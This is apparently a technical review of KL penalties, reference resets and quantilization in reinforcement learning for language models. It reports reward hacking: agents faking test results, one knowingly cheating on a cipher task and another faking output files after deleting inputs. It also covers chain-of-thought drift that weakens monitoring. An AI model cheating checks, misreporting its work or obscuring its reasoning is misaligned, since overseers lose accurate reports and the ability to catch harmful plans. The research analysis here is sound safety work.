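DeepSeek-R1, the company's more polished model, went through several training stages, and its first reinforcement learning stage used the same β and the same 400-step interval. DeepSeek set a very loose clip of 10 on the ratio between the learner and the sampling policy, so a response could become 11 times as likely before the clip took effect, and the clip set no lower limit on the ratio.

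In the second reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. If DeepSeek still replaced the reference every 400 steps, the last new reference, set at step 1,600, had already been trained on these rewards for 300 steps.

### Resets in training for shorter reasoning

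In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) also refresh the reference, but their goal is for models to reach correct answers with less reasoning. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every reasoning token. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.67 after 400.

The learner could change too fast, learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The researchers therefore penalized divergence from a reference that they replaced with the current learner at regular intervals. They chose the interval and β that gave the best accuracy in training without the discount, then used the same values with the discount.

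For Qwen2.5 7B, average response length on GSM8K fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91 percent. Phi-4, a larger model, gained accuracy on three harder tests and lost about one point on a fourth, and its responses were much shorter on all four. Every run used a moving reference, so the experiment doesn't show that the refreshes prevented a collapse.

In principle, a KL penalty with a refreshed reference only slows the shortening of responses, because once the shortened model becomes the new reference, the penalty no longer pulls the learner back towards longer reasoning. When Ayoub and colleagues made the discount steeper, responses kept getting shorter and accuracy could fall, so the main safeguard is the choice of the discount factor γ.

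| Training | β | When the reference changed | Other changes at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath*, iterative version | 0.04 | At each iteration | Retrained reward model |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | None reported |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | When scores fell or levelled off | Cleared optimizer state, sometimes new data, rewards or sampling |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Tuned for accuracy | At a tuned, regular interval | None reported |

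### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues ask why a capable starting model doesn't guarantee fast learning. They measure the starting model's quality by its response coverage. For one prompt, let p be the probability that the model gives a response with the highest possible reward. The model then needs an average of 1/p tries to produce such a response. Response coverage is the average of 1/p over all prompts, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

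If p is 0.17, coverage is about 6, and drawing 25 responses misses the best one less than 1 percent of the time. The theory shows that reinforcement learning may still make the best response extremely rare, even while the average reward keeps rising, which the researchers call coverage collapse.

It can happen with only a few kinds of response. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and probability 0.17, a second has a reward of 0.95 and probability 0.60, and thousands of worthless responses share the remaining 0.23. The average reward is 0.74. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each response, the exact policy gradient raises each score at the rate

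π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward ).

At the start, this is 0.17 × 0.26, or about 0.04, for the best response and 0.60 × 0.21, or about 0.13, for the second. The second gains about three times as fast because the model already gives it more often, so it takes probability from the best response as well as from the worthless ones. Under these equations, without a penalty, the probability of the best response falls to about one in 200,000 while the average reward climbs to nearly 0.95. The learner then almost never samples the response it needs to learn from. At a learning rate of 0.2, the best response needs more than 10 million steps to overtake the second.

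The lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove is for problems of this sort. Let ε be the allowed shortfall from the maximum reward, no larger than 1/64. For each such ε, they construct a problem where the starting model's coverage is at most 6, yet coverage during training grows to

exp( Θ(1/√ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number of steps is at least proportional to that value divided by α√ε, where α is the learning rate. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the exponent.

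The bound holds with exact gradients, so noise and shared weights don't explain it. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't help at any coefficient β. Coming within ε of the maximum requires β to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has a strong effect only after coverage has already collapsed.

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. The researchers expect collapse in real training too because their example is so simple, but they demonstrated it on a small artificial problem, not a language model.

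### Convergence with resets

With resets, each stage can have a large β, because the small improvements add up. In the example above, an exact stage at β = 0.1 raises the odds of the best response against the second by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65. The probability of the best response never falls, and rises from 0.17 to 0.32 after one stage and to 0.90 after seven.

The convergence rate for exact stages has a short proof. T stages at β have the same optimum as one stage at β/T with the starting model as the reference. Compare that optimum with a policy that samples from the starting model but keeps only the best responses. This policy earns the maximum reward, and its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p). The optimum must score at least as well on the regularized objective, so its reward falls short of the maximum by at most

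(β/T) · ln(1/p).

Huang and colleagues extend this to stages that are only nearly exact. The shortfall after T stages is at most β · ln(2C)/T, where C is the starting model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, 249 stages are enough to bring the shortfall down to 0.01 or less.

The catch is in "nearly exact". Each stage has to end within a KL divergence of

1 / ( 64 · C · T² · ln(eT) )

of its own optimum, which is about 0.000000006 nats in this example. Even then, the promise that each policy gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model is certain to hold only for about 80 percent of prompts. The tolerance is a sufficient condition, so looser training may also work, but then the theorem doesn't cover it.

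For complete guarantees that include the steps needed in each stage, the researchers assume bounded rewards and softmax linear policies. Such a policy computes fixed features of each prompt and response, and training only changes how it weighs them. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features. Under these assumptions, the number of steps needed by one version of PPO with resets grows with C and with 1/ε³, so halving the allowed shortfall ε takes about eight times as many steps. Language models change their features as they train, so the theory describes a simplified version of the real problem.

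### PPO, GRPO and Kimi-style training

In this account, the reference policy in PPO and GRPO makes each stage easy because the gradient stays informative if the learner stays near a policy that still samples good responses. When training reuses a batch, a few responses whose probability has changed a lot can dominate the estimates, and clipping limits their weight. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping complements the KL penalty and doesn't replace it.

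They also cover the loss behind Kimi K1.5 and K2, models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has no separate KL term. For each sampled response, it minimizes

( β · ln[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − ( r(y) − average reward ) )².

If β is 0.5 and a response earns 0.3 more than average, the target log-ratio is 0.6, which makes the response about 1.8 times as likely as under the reference. The target therefore still depends on the reference, which the Kimi recipes update during training. Using the average reward makes the target slightly wrong because the exact KL-regularized optimum requires a different constant, but a larger β keeps this error small. Online versions of DPO that draw new responses and keep a fixed reference have the same optimum as ordinary KL-regularized training, so they risk the same collapse.

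Actual training recipes only loosely match the theory. In the theory, β is about as large as the range of the rewards, while DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and NVIDIA used 0.0001. The reference in the theory also resets with every new batch of responses, whereas DeepSeek-R1 generated a new batch every 16 steps and went through 25 batches between resets. The researchers note that developers commonly take only one to four steps per batch, and either drop the penalty or treat it as if the reference were fixed. Their theorem is therefore a reason to try stronger penalties with resets, but it does little to explain why the weak ones worked.

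### Maximum reward against limited optimization

Huang and colleagues treat the highest-reward response as optimal and consider an algorithm good if it finds that response quickly. Taylor designed the quantilizer on the assumption that the reward leaves something out, so the highest-scoring response may be the worst one to give.

The example with three kinds of response can illustrate either view. Suppose the response with reward 1 is a program that fakes its test results, and the response with reward 0.95 is an honest program that misses a few cases. Plain policy-gradient training makes the fake very rare and keeps it that way for millions of steps, while training with exact stages and resets makes it the usual response after seven stages. Coverage collapse under plain training therefore protects the developer here, but only by accident, and it would do harm if the fake were the common response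 at the start.

Developers can, however, run fewer stages. If each stage is solved exactly, the ceilings on the density ratio multiply, so two stages at β = 1 with rewards between 0 and 1 allow a ratio of at most about 7.4. Choosing the number of resets is then much like choosing q for a quantilizer. None of the recipes above sets such a limit, and at their values of β even one stage would exceed any useful limit.

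There is also a limit on how much more likely any response can become. For any number of stages T, the final policy makes a response at most 1/p times as likely as it was under the starting model, where p is the starting model's total probability of the best responses. This is because the policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(T · r(y)/β)/Z, and the best responses alone contribute p · exp(T · r_max/β) to Z. As T goes to infinity, the policy approaches a quantilizer with q = p, which samples only from the best responses, in the same proportions as the starting model.

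The conflict between convergence and quantilization therefore depends on how often the starting model gives the best responses. If it gives one of them half the time, training to the maximum can at most double the expected cost on that prompt, whatever the cost is. If it gives one only once in a million responses, the same training can multiply the expected cost by a million.

### How much verifiable rewards help

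The usual reply is that checking the answer directly is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. NVIDIA's researchers go further and write that verifiable rewards are reliable and don't have the weaknesses of learned ones.

A strict pass-or-fail reward does help limit cheating, because training can multiply the probability of a passing response by at most 1/p, where p is the starting model's pass rate. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly 30 percent of the time and passes by cheating once in 10,000 responses. Both kinds of response earn a reward of 1, so exact training raises their probabilities in the same proportion, and cheating rises to at most about one in 3,000 responses, however many times the developers reset the reference.

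This protection disappears on problems the model can't yet solve. If cheating is the only way to pass, p is one in 10,000 and exact training makes cheating certain. The trick will probably turn up in a long run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses, so a trick that worked on every problem and appeared once in 10,000 responses would have turned up about 530 times, even without reinforcement. All prompts share the same weights, so a habit learned on hard problems may then spread to easy ones.

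Partial credit also weakens the protection, because cheating can score higher than honest work. NVIDIA rewarded programs by the fraction of tests they passed, so a program that passes all ten tests by cheating scores 1, while an honest program that passes nine scores 0.9. Ayoub and colleagues discount rewards by length, so a shortcut that skips the reasoning scores higher than a full solution.

Even a relatively strong KL penalty may not prevent such cheating. In the UK AI Security Institute experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models often exploited loopholes in computed rewards even with β set to 0.005 or 0.02. The larger value is 20 times DeepSeek-R1's and 200 times NVIDIA's. The researchers planted the loopholes, so the result doesn't show how often real checks have them, but it does show that a reward isn't safe to maximize just because it is computed.

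The reasoning runs also had problems, though milder ones. In NVIDIA's third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop, so the researchers added a penalty for that. When Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount to whole responses instead of only the reasoning, the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. For NVIDIA's science problems, a program had extracted the answers from existing texts. The researchers kept only the problems where GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the extracted one, so the answer key depended partly on those two models.

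Verifiable rewards thus address this concern well for mathematics problems with a short, certain answer that the starting model already finds fairly often. They address it poorly for programming, where a response can interfere with its own test. Developers can identify risky prompts in advance by measuring how often the first reference model passes each one. If it passes a prompt once in 10,000 tries, training can make the passing responses up to 10,000 times more likely. Developers could read those rare responses before training reinforces them.

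## Training without a reference policy

Many developers have removed the KL penalty by setting its coefficient β to 0, rather than keeping the penalty and resetting the reference policy. Training then needs no reference policy. Lambert writes that developers of reasoning models often did this to improve learning, and that in 2026 the penalty is also disappearing from training recipes for agents, which use tools such as a command line.

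Under a pass-or-fail reward, any positive β determines how the optimal policy divides probability among passing responses. Even DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 does this, though it is too small to put a useful ceiling on the density ratio. The exponential tilt keeps passing responses in the same proportions as under the reference policy, so a cheat that was rare among them stays rare. With β = 0, every policy that always passes is an exact optimum, including one that always cheats, and the path of training determines which of these policies the learner approaches.

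### Recipes and their reasons

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, has no KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes asynchronous reinforcement learning in which agents learn continuously from long interactions. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He adds that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

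Lambert offers two more general explanations. First, verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, so the penalty has less to prevent. Second, in agent interactions of 20 or more turns, the learner's probabilities can differ so much from the sampling policy's that training becomes unstable before drift from the starting model causes trouble.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with β = 0 to complete tasks in a computer terminal. The main model started from Qwen 3.5 9B, with no added supervised stage. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of such tasks, rose from 49.4 to 65.6 percent. With access to the same tools, its score on AIME mathematics problems rose from 72.2 to 93.3 percent, although the training tasks did not come from that competition.

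Lambert, a co-author, says the team tested a small KL penalty and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. He gives no figures for either effect, which makes the trade-off hard to judge.

Runs in this project often collapsed after about 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made training more stable by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and making the simulated computers more reliable. The more reliable computers sometimes allowed smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. These changes address the causes of instability more directly than a KL penalty does, but they don't replace the penalty's other function, which is to discourage behaviour that the starting model rarely shows.

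The same project also shows the risk of relying on verifiable rewards. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 14,601 tasks that another model had generated. It judged the checks too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76.4 percent of them, and found that another 10.9 percent gave the answer away. Only 7.7 percent had no problem. The team repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. Training on the repaired tasks produced a better model than training on the originals, which had raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score to only 59.8 percent.

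Even after training on repaired tasks, the model sometimes cheated. A light inspection of its benchmark runs found two clear cases. In one, the model had to recover a cipher key by analysing the cipher's output, but it read the key directly from the program. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating but submitted the solution anyway because the instructions did not forbid it. In the other, the model accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Without the same inspection of the starting model or of a run with a KL penalty, it is unclear whether removing the penalty contributed.

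### Does Kimi have a reference policy?

Lambert's description of Kimi seems to conflict with the analysis by Huang and colleagues, who treat the loss behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 as a form of KL-regularized training with reference resets. For each response, that loss sets a target for the log-ratio between the learner and another policy, so it requires a second policy.

Lambert is right that Kimi has no reference policy in the usual sense, since no checkpoint stays fixed as an anchor and the loss has no separate KL term. Huang and colleagues are also right that the loss still regularizes, because it compares the learner with a recent copy of itself, which is in effect the sampling policy.

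The difference matters when training continues for several batches. If β is 0.5 and a response keeps earning 0.3 more reward than average, a fixed checkpoint would hold the target at about 1.8 times the response's original probability. When the comparison moves with the learner, the increases compound, and the target after five batches is about 20 times the original probability. In practice, the average reward rises as good responses become common, which shrinks the later increases, but nothing pulls the learner back toward its starting point.

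For optimization, regularizing toward a recent copy of the policy may be better than using no reference, since coverage collapse can also occur with β = 0. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, it reduces the number of rounds of generating responses as well as the number of gradient steps. They distinguish this use from the more familiar one of correcting for the age of a batch. Kimi uses its copy for both purposes, but neither involves a checkpoint that anyone has reason to trust.

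### Limits relative to the sampling policy

Recipes without a reference policy still limit how far the learner can move from the sampling policy, because one program usually generates responses and another computes the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities. The generating copy may also be out of date, by up to four steps in the TMax recipe. When the probabilities differ too much, the responses no longer represent what the learner would do, and the updates become unreliable. Lambert reports that instability in TMax increased after 10 turns of interaction and was absent below 5.

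TMax uses DPPO, which compares each sampled token's probability under the learner and under the sampling policy. If the two differ by more than 0.1, the token doesn't count toward the update. Lambert describes similar rules in GLM-5 and Kimi, which ignore tokens whose probabilities have drifted too far apart. PPO's older clip uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead. This ratio can be very noisy for rare tokens, since a numerical error that changes a probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 can double the ratio even though the change has no practical effect.

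Limiting the difference makes sense for stability, but it is looser than a ratio limit for improbable tokens, where a quantilizer would be strict. A clip that allows ratios up to 1.28, as DAPO's does, holds a token with a probability of 0.0001 to 0.000128 in the next batch, and the token needs 35 batches to reach a probability of one half. A limit of 0.1 on the difference would let it get there in five. TMax's low learning rate makes such jumps unlikely, but the limit itself doesn't prevent them.

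Neither rule bounds total divergence, and the same is true of any limit relative to the sampling policy. Ignoring a token removes only its direct contribution to an update, so its probability can still change when other tokens change the shared weights.

### Why on-policy learning stays close

Without a penalty or a fixed anchor, the main remaining restraint is on-policy learning's tendency to find solutions near the starting model. *RL's Razor* provides the best-known evidence of this tendency. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task.

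They measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

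The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(starting model ‖ trained model), measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones while the researchers tested its memory of clothing pictures, a curve fitted to this KL accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). This is the figure usually cited, including by Lambert in his lecture. In the language models, R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates, but the relationship could also be looser in larger models.

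In the image experiment, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. The researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest in KL to the starting network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the outputs the network learns to produce rather than from the algorithm itself.

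A comparison of four methods on the chemistry task showed why reinforcement learning usually stays close to the starting model. GRPO, which learns from the model's own successes and failures, and a simpler method that learns only from its successes both moved the model less than supervised training and SimPO, which used responses collected elsewhere. Using the model's own samples therefore mattered more than learning from mistakes. Training on those samples can only reinforce responses the model already produces, whereas outside examples can move it in any direction.

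### Why a tendency is not a bound

*RL's Razor* also has a theorem that, for pass-or-fail rewards, policy gradient training converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL(policy ‖ starting model). If the model could represent any distribution, that policy would be equivalent to sampling from the starting model and keeping only passing responses. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the starting model's pass rate, the same policy that endless reference resets approach.

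If training really ended at the solution nearest the starting model, setting β = 0 would weaken the safety argument very little. But that solution can be far away, because it lies ln(1/p) nats from a starting model with a pass rate of p. For a model that passes once in 10,000 tries, the distance is 9.2 nats. The nearest solution also cheats if cheating is the only way to pass.

The theorem also requires a convex set of possible policies, meaning that an average of any two policies in the set is also in it, which neural networks don't guarantee. The proof treats training as a series of projections that alternately move the policy toward passing responses and back to the nearest policy the model can represent, but ordinary gradient steps can end at a different policy.

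Suppose a model gives one passing response with probability 0.2, another with probability 0.1, and a failing response the rest of the time. The nearest always-passing policy keeps the two passing responses in their original ratio of 2 to 1. But suppose each response has its own adjustable score, as in the coverage-collapse example, and training follows the exact gradient. By the time the model passes 99 percent of the time, the first response is about 14 times as common as the second, and the ratio keeps growing. This helps if the first response is honest and the second is a cheat, but in the reverse case the honest solution nearly disappears, even though it earns the same reward. A small KL penalty toward the starting model would eventually restore the original ratio, because only the penalty distinguishes between responses with equal rewards.

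There is also a gap between the theorem and the forgetting result, because they use opposite directions of KL. The theorem minimizes KL(trained ‖ starting), whereas forgetting tracks KL(starting ‖ trained), which barely rises when a model adds new behaviour. The difference hardly matters for lost abilities, because in the image network KL(trained ‖ starting) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. It matters more for harm, because a model could add a new harmful behaviour while KL(starting ‖ trained) barely rises and its scores on all six benchmarks stay the same.

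The researchers note that they tested only moderate-sized models and did not study online methods that learn from outdated samples. Asynchronous agent training learns from such samples, though those in TMax are at most a few steps old. The evidence that on-policy learning stays close to the starting model is therefore weakest for the agent recipes that now depend on it.

### Few tokens change, but they matter

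*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines the same tendency token by token. The team took responses to AIME problems from two models trained with verifiable rewards and compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of the pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. One model was trained using DAPO without a KL term, and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO with stricter limits.

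The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL with a maximum of ln 2, was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same pretrained model changed far more positions. Dropping the KL term therefore didn't make the model change at every position. The two reinforcement learning runs differed in more than the KL penalty, so the gap between 83 and 98 percent doesn't measure the penalty's effect.

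The team then generated text with one model, but took the next token from the other wherever their predictions differed greatly.

| Trained model and direction of the swap | Share of tokens changed | Average tokens changed | Accuracy on AIME 2024 before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens put into pretrained model's text | 3.9% | 38 | 8% | over 25% |
| Pretrained tokens put into SimpleRL's text | 5.0% | 29 | 26% | under 8.3% |
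| DAPO tokens put into pretrained model's text | 7.8% | 280 | 8% | over 44% |
| Pretrained tokens put into DAPO's text | 10.1% | 173 | 45% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens accounts for nearly all the gain from training, in either direction. Most replacements were ordinary words that a reader would consider interchangeable. Even where the models disagreed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 percent with SimpleRL.

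Such a model stays close to the pretrained one in the sense that it mostly chooses among continuations that were also likely under the pretrained model. But small changes at a few positions can add up to a large divergence. If a trained model's chosen tokens were on average twice as likely as before at 280 positions, and equally likely everywhere else, the log-ratio for the whole response would be 194 nats. The swaps also show that a handful of tokens can redirect everything that follows.

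On average, changes were largest near the beginning of a response, which is also where Qi, Panda and colleagues found that aligned models differ most from pretrained ones on harmful requests. Changing the opening can be enough to undo a refusal, so a low share of changed tokens wouldn't show that refusals survived training. The AIME problems involve no refusals, however, so the two findings don't show that this training removes them.

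The measure also can't detect the changes that matter most in a quantilizer argument. If a token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0003, which counts as almost no change, even though the density ratio is 100,000. Most of the team's comparisons also leave out the least likely tokens, as the sampling program does, though checks against the fuller distributions gave similar patterns.

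The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO and lowered the upper clip, measured relative to the sampling policy, from 0.28 to 0.2. Fewer positions changed, but the largest changes became larger. Limiting each step can therefore affect how drift is distributed over a response without capping total drift.

### The language-drift theorems

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model words its reasoning, so with β = 0, nothing in the objective keeps the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) in ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) investigates the consequences.

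The paper treats human language as an unknown but fixed distribution over pairs of a chain of thought and an answer, given a prompt. It defines language drift as KL(human language ‖ model), averaged over prompts. It then proves three theorems:

1. A run on verifiable rewards can have unlimited drift even if its expected reward never falls.
2. A supervised run has a finite limit on drift, as long as its loss on the distribution behind the training examples never rises.
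3. For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward.

The theorems assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. They also assume that human language, the supervised examples and every model give each possible text a nonzero probability. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The proof of the first theorem mixes the starting model with a policy that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the reasoning a person would be least likely to write. As this policy's share of the mixture increases, the reward never falls, but human-like reasoning becomes arbitrarily rare, so the drift grows without limit. The reward therefore doesn't rule out such a path, but the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would take it, and nothing in an ordinary training run specifically favours the least human-like text.

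The limit in the second theorem is finite but can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training examples. If each token of some 100-token passage is twice as likely in human language as in the examples, the ratio for that passage is 2 to the power of 100, and the limit on drift exceeds 10^30 nats. Real supervised training can also break the theorem's condition. For example, training of InstructGPT's supervised baseline continued long after the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise.

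Sullivan and Koller read the third theorem as evidence that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof doesn't show this, because the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people answer a kind of question correctly 90 percent of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but gives correct responses more often. Every chain of thought it produces is still one that a person might have written, but its drift is about 0.6 nats at 99.99 percent accuracy. The drift tends to infinity as accuracy approaches 100 percent, because wrong human answers become vanishingly rare in the model's output.

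By comparison, a model that writes normally half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The definition thus gives nearly the same score to a perfectly readable model and to one that is unreadable half the time. It measures how much human writing the model has stopped producing, which is related to readability but not the same thing.

The paper's reply concerns problems that people rarely solve. If human reasoning on such a problem is nearly always wrong, a model that kept that reasoning but gave correct answers would be using the words with a different meaning, which would make its reasoning less readable. But a model could also learn to write the rare chains of thought that are both human-like and correct, if any exist. The theorem doesn't determine which of these happens.

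Sullivan and Koller say that their proofs don't predict how much a real run will drift. The drift needed for a given reward depends on the task, and a particular supervised run may drift more than one trained on verifiable rewards. They cite *RL's Razor* as a reason to expect little drift on familiar tasks, and hypothesize that language drifts mainly when a model has to discover something new. This fits the ln(1/p) calculation, since a problem that the starting model almost never solves requires a larger move.

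### Testing whether others can follow the reasoning

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K math problems. They trained each model with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, using five random seeds for each. Nobody can measure divergence from human language directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning.

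They cut each chain of thought at ten points and gave three instruction-tuned models the text before each cut, without the question. These models had to predict the answer that the original model would give, whether or not it was correct. In the table, a negative difference means that reasoning from the reinforcement learning run was harder to follow than that from a supervised checkpoint of similar accuracy.

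| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 |

Qwen had the largest gain in accuracy and no loss of readability. It could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing after its answer and made up further questions, and the scoring counted only its last answer. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems at first and had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow.

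The pattern supports the hypothesis, but three models and one dataset are too few to separate the effect of a task's novelty from other differences between the models. Llama and Gemma were still wrong most of the time after reinforcement learning, so some of their reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was confused, not because they had developed their own way of writing. Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because only the supervised models had human-written solutions to imitate.

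In another test, models trained by the same method but with different seeds were given each other's reasoning to interpret. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained with reinforcement learning did this less well than the supervised models. If this also holds for larger models, a developer couldn't rely on a second model, trained the same way with a different seed, to interpret reasoning that people can't read. None of the experiments varied a KL penalty or tested the third theorem.

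### What the penalty could do for readable reasoning

Even a very small KL penalty could help keep a model's outputs readable. Kwa and colleagues found a string of gibberish with a log-probability of about −10 per token. With β = 0.001 and a fixed reference, raising a response's reward from 0 to 1 can offset at most 1,000 nats of divergence, which about 100 tokens of such gibberish would use up. For longer stretches, the penalty would exceed the gain in reward, though the same penalty would hardly restrain a harmful plan.

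Milder drift of 0.2 nats per token would still be worthwhile for the learner, because a 2,000-token chain of thought would use less than half of the same budget. A reference that moves with the learner protects even less against drift, because unusual wording becomes part of the reference at the next reset. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a small penalty and regular resets, and it still mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but lowered performance.

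Reasoning that people can't read can still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write passages that people can't understand, and that removing those passages considerably reduced the models' performance. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a fragment that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in GPT-5's reasoning. It consists of stray quotation marks and phrases such as "Ear illusions".

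Language drift matters because monitoring a model's reasoning can catch harmful plans that a KL penalty would let through. In the TMax case, the inspectors could tell that the cheating was deliberate because the model had written in plain English that it was cheating. Developers lose that evidence if a model's language drifts far enough, and setting β = 0 removes the term that penalizes drift.

Developers who train without a reference policy can still measure how far the model drifts from its starting point. Lambert shows the public logs of a run that started from the pretrained OLMo-2-7B and used β = 0 for about a million episodes, recording the KL divergence from the starting model without penalizing it. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, which Lambert considers healthy. Recording the divergence per token, separately for the reasoning and the answer, would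 help developers tell a change of language from longer reasoning. They would still have to read samples to find out whether the new language hides anything.

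## Pretraining data as the anchor

Developers who drop the reference policy can instead anchor a model to a body of text, usually from the pretraining data, by continuing to train it to predict that text. The text stays the same from one training stage to the next. But it restrains the model differently from a KL penalty, and it does little to restrain the rare events that a quantilizer is meant to limit.

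### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

The method comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues maximized

E_RL[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_D[ ln π(d) ].

In the first expectation, x is a customer's prompt, y is the learner's response and r is the reward model's score. The logarithm after β is the usual KL penalty toward the supervised checkpoint. In the last term, d is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, ln π(d) is the log-probability the learner gives it, and γ is the term's weight. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary PPO. The method is called PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means the model trained this way.

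"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" set the KL coefficient β to 0.02 and the pretraining loss coefficient γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every response. A run of 256,000 responses therefore included about 2 million pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. With only four examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. In preliminary tests, 32 examples per response gave somewhat better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

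The purpose was to restore benchmark scores that had fallen during fine-tuning. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
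| SQuAD, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt contained worked examples, and less when it didn't. The contrast was sharper in the two smaller models, where the mix raised SQuAD scores by 10 and 11 points with worked examples but changed them by less than 0.2 points without. A prompt with several worked examples looks more like a web page that repeats a pattern, which may be why training on web pages better protected the models' ability to use such examples.

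A stronger KL penalty had reduced reward substantially without fully restoring performance on SQuAD or DROP, whereas a γ of 27.8 worked at every model size with little loss of reward. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that pretraining data is critical for keeping the pretrained model's abilities. The KL penalty was still needed with pretraining text in the mix, since human ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

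The mix also brought back traits developers may not want. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, PPO-ptx scored lower than plain PPO in 16 of 18 comparisons across model sizes, prompts and scoring rules. Web text repeats many of those misconceptions, so a model that keeps training on it may retain them. The pretraining term also didn't keep toxicity near the pretrained model's level when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language. With that prompt, the 6-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model had an average toxicity of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for plain PPO and 0.26 for GPT-3 of the same size.

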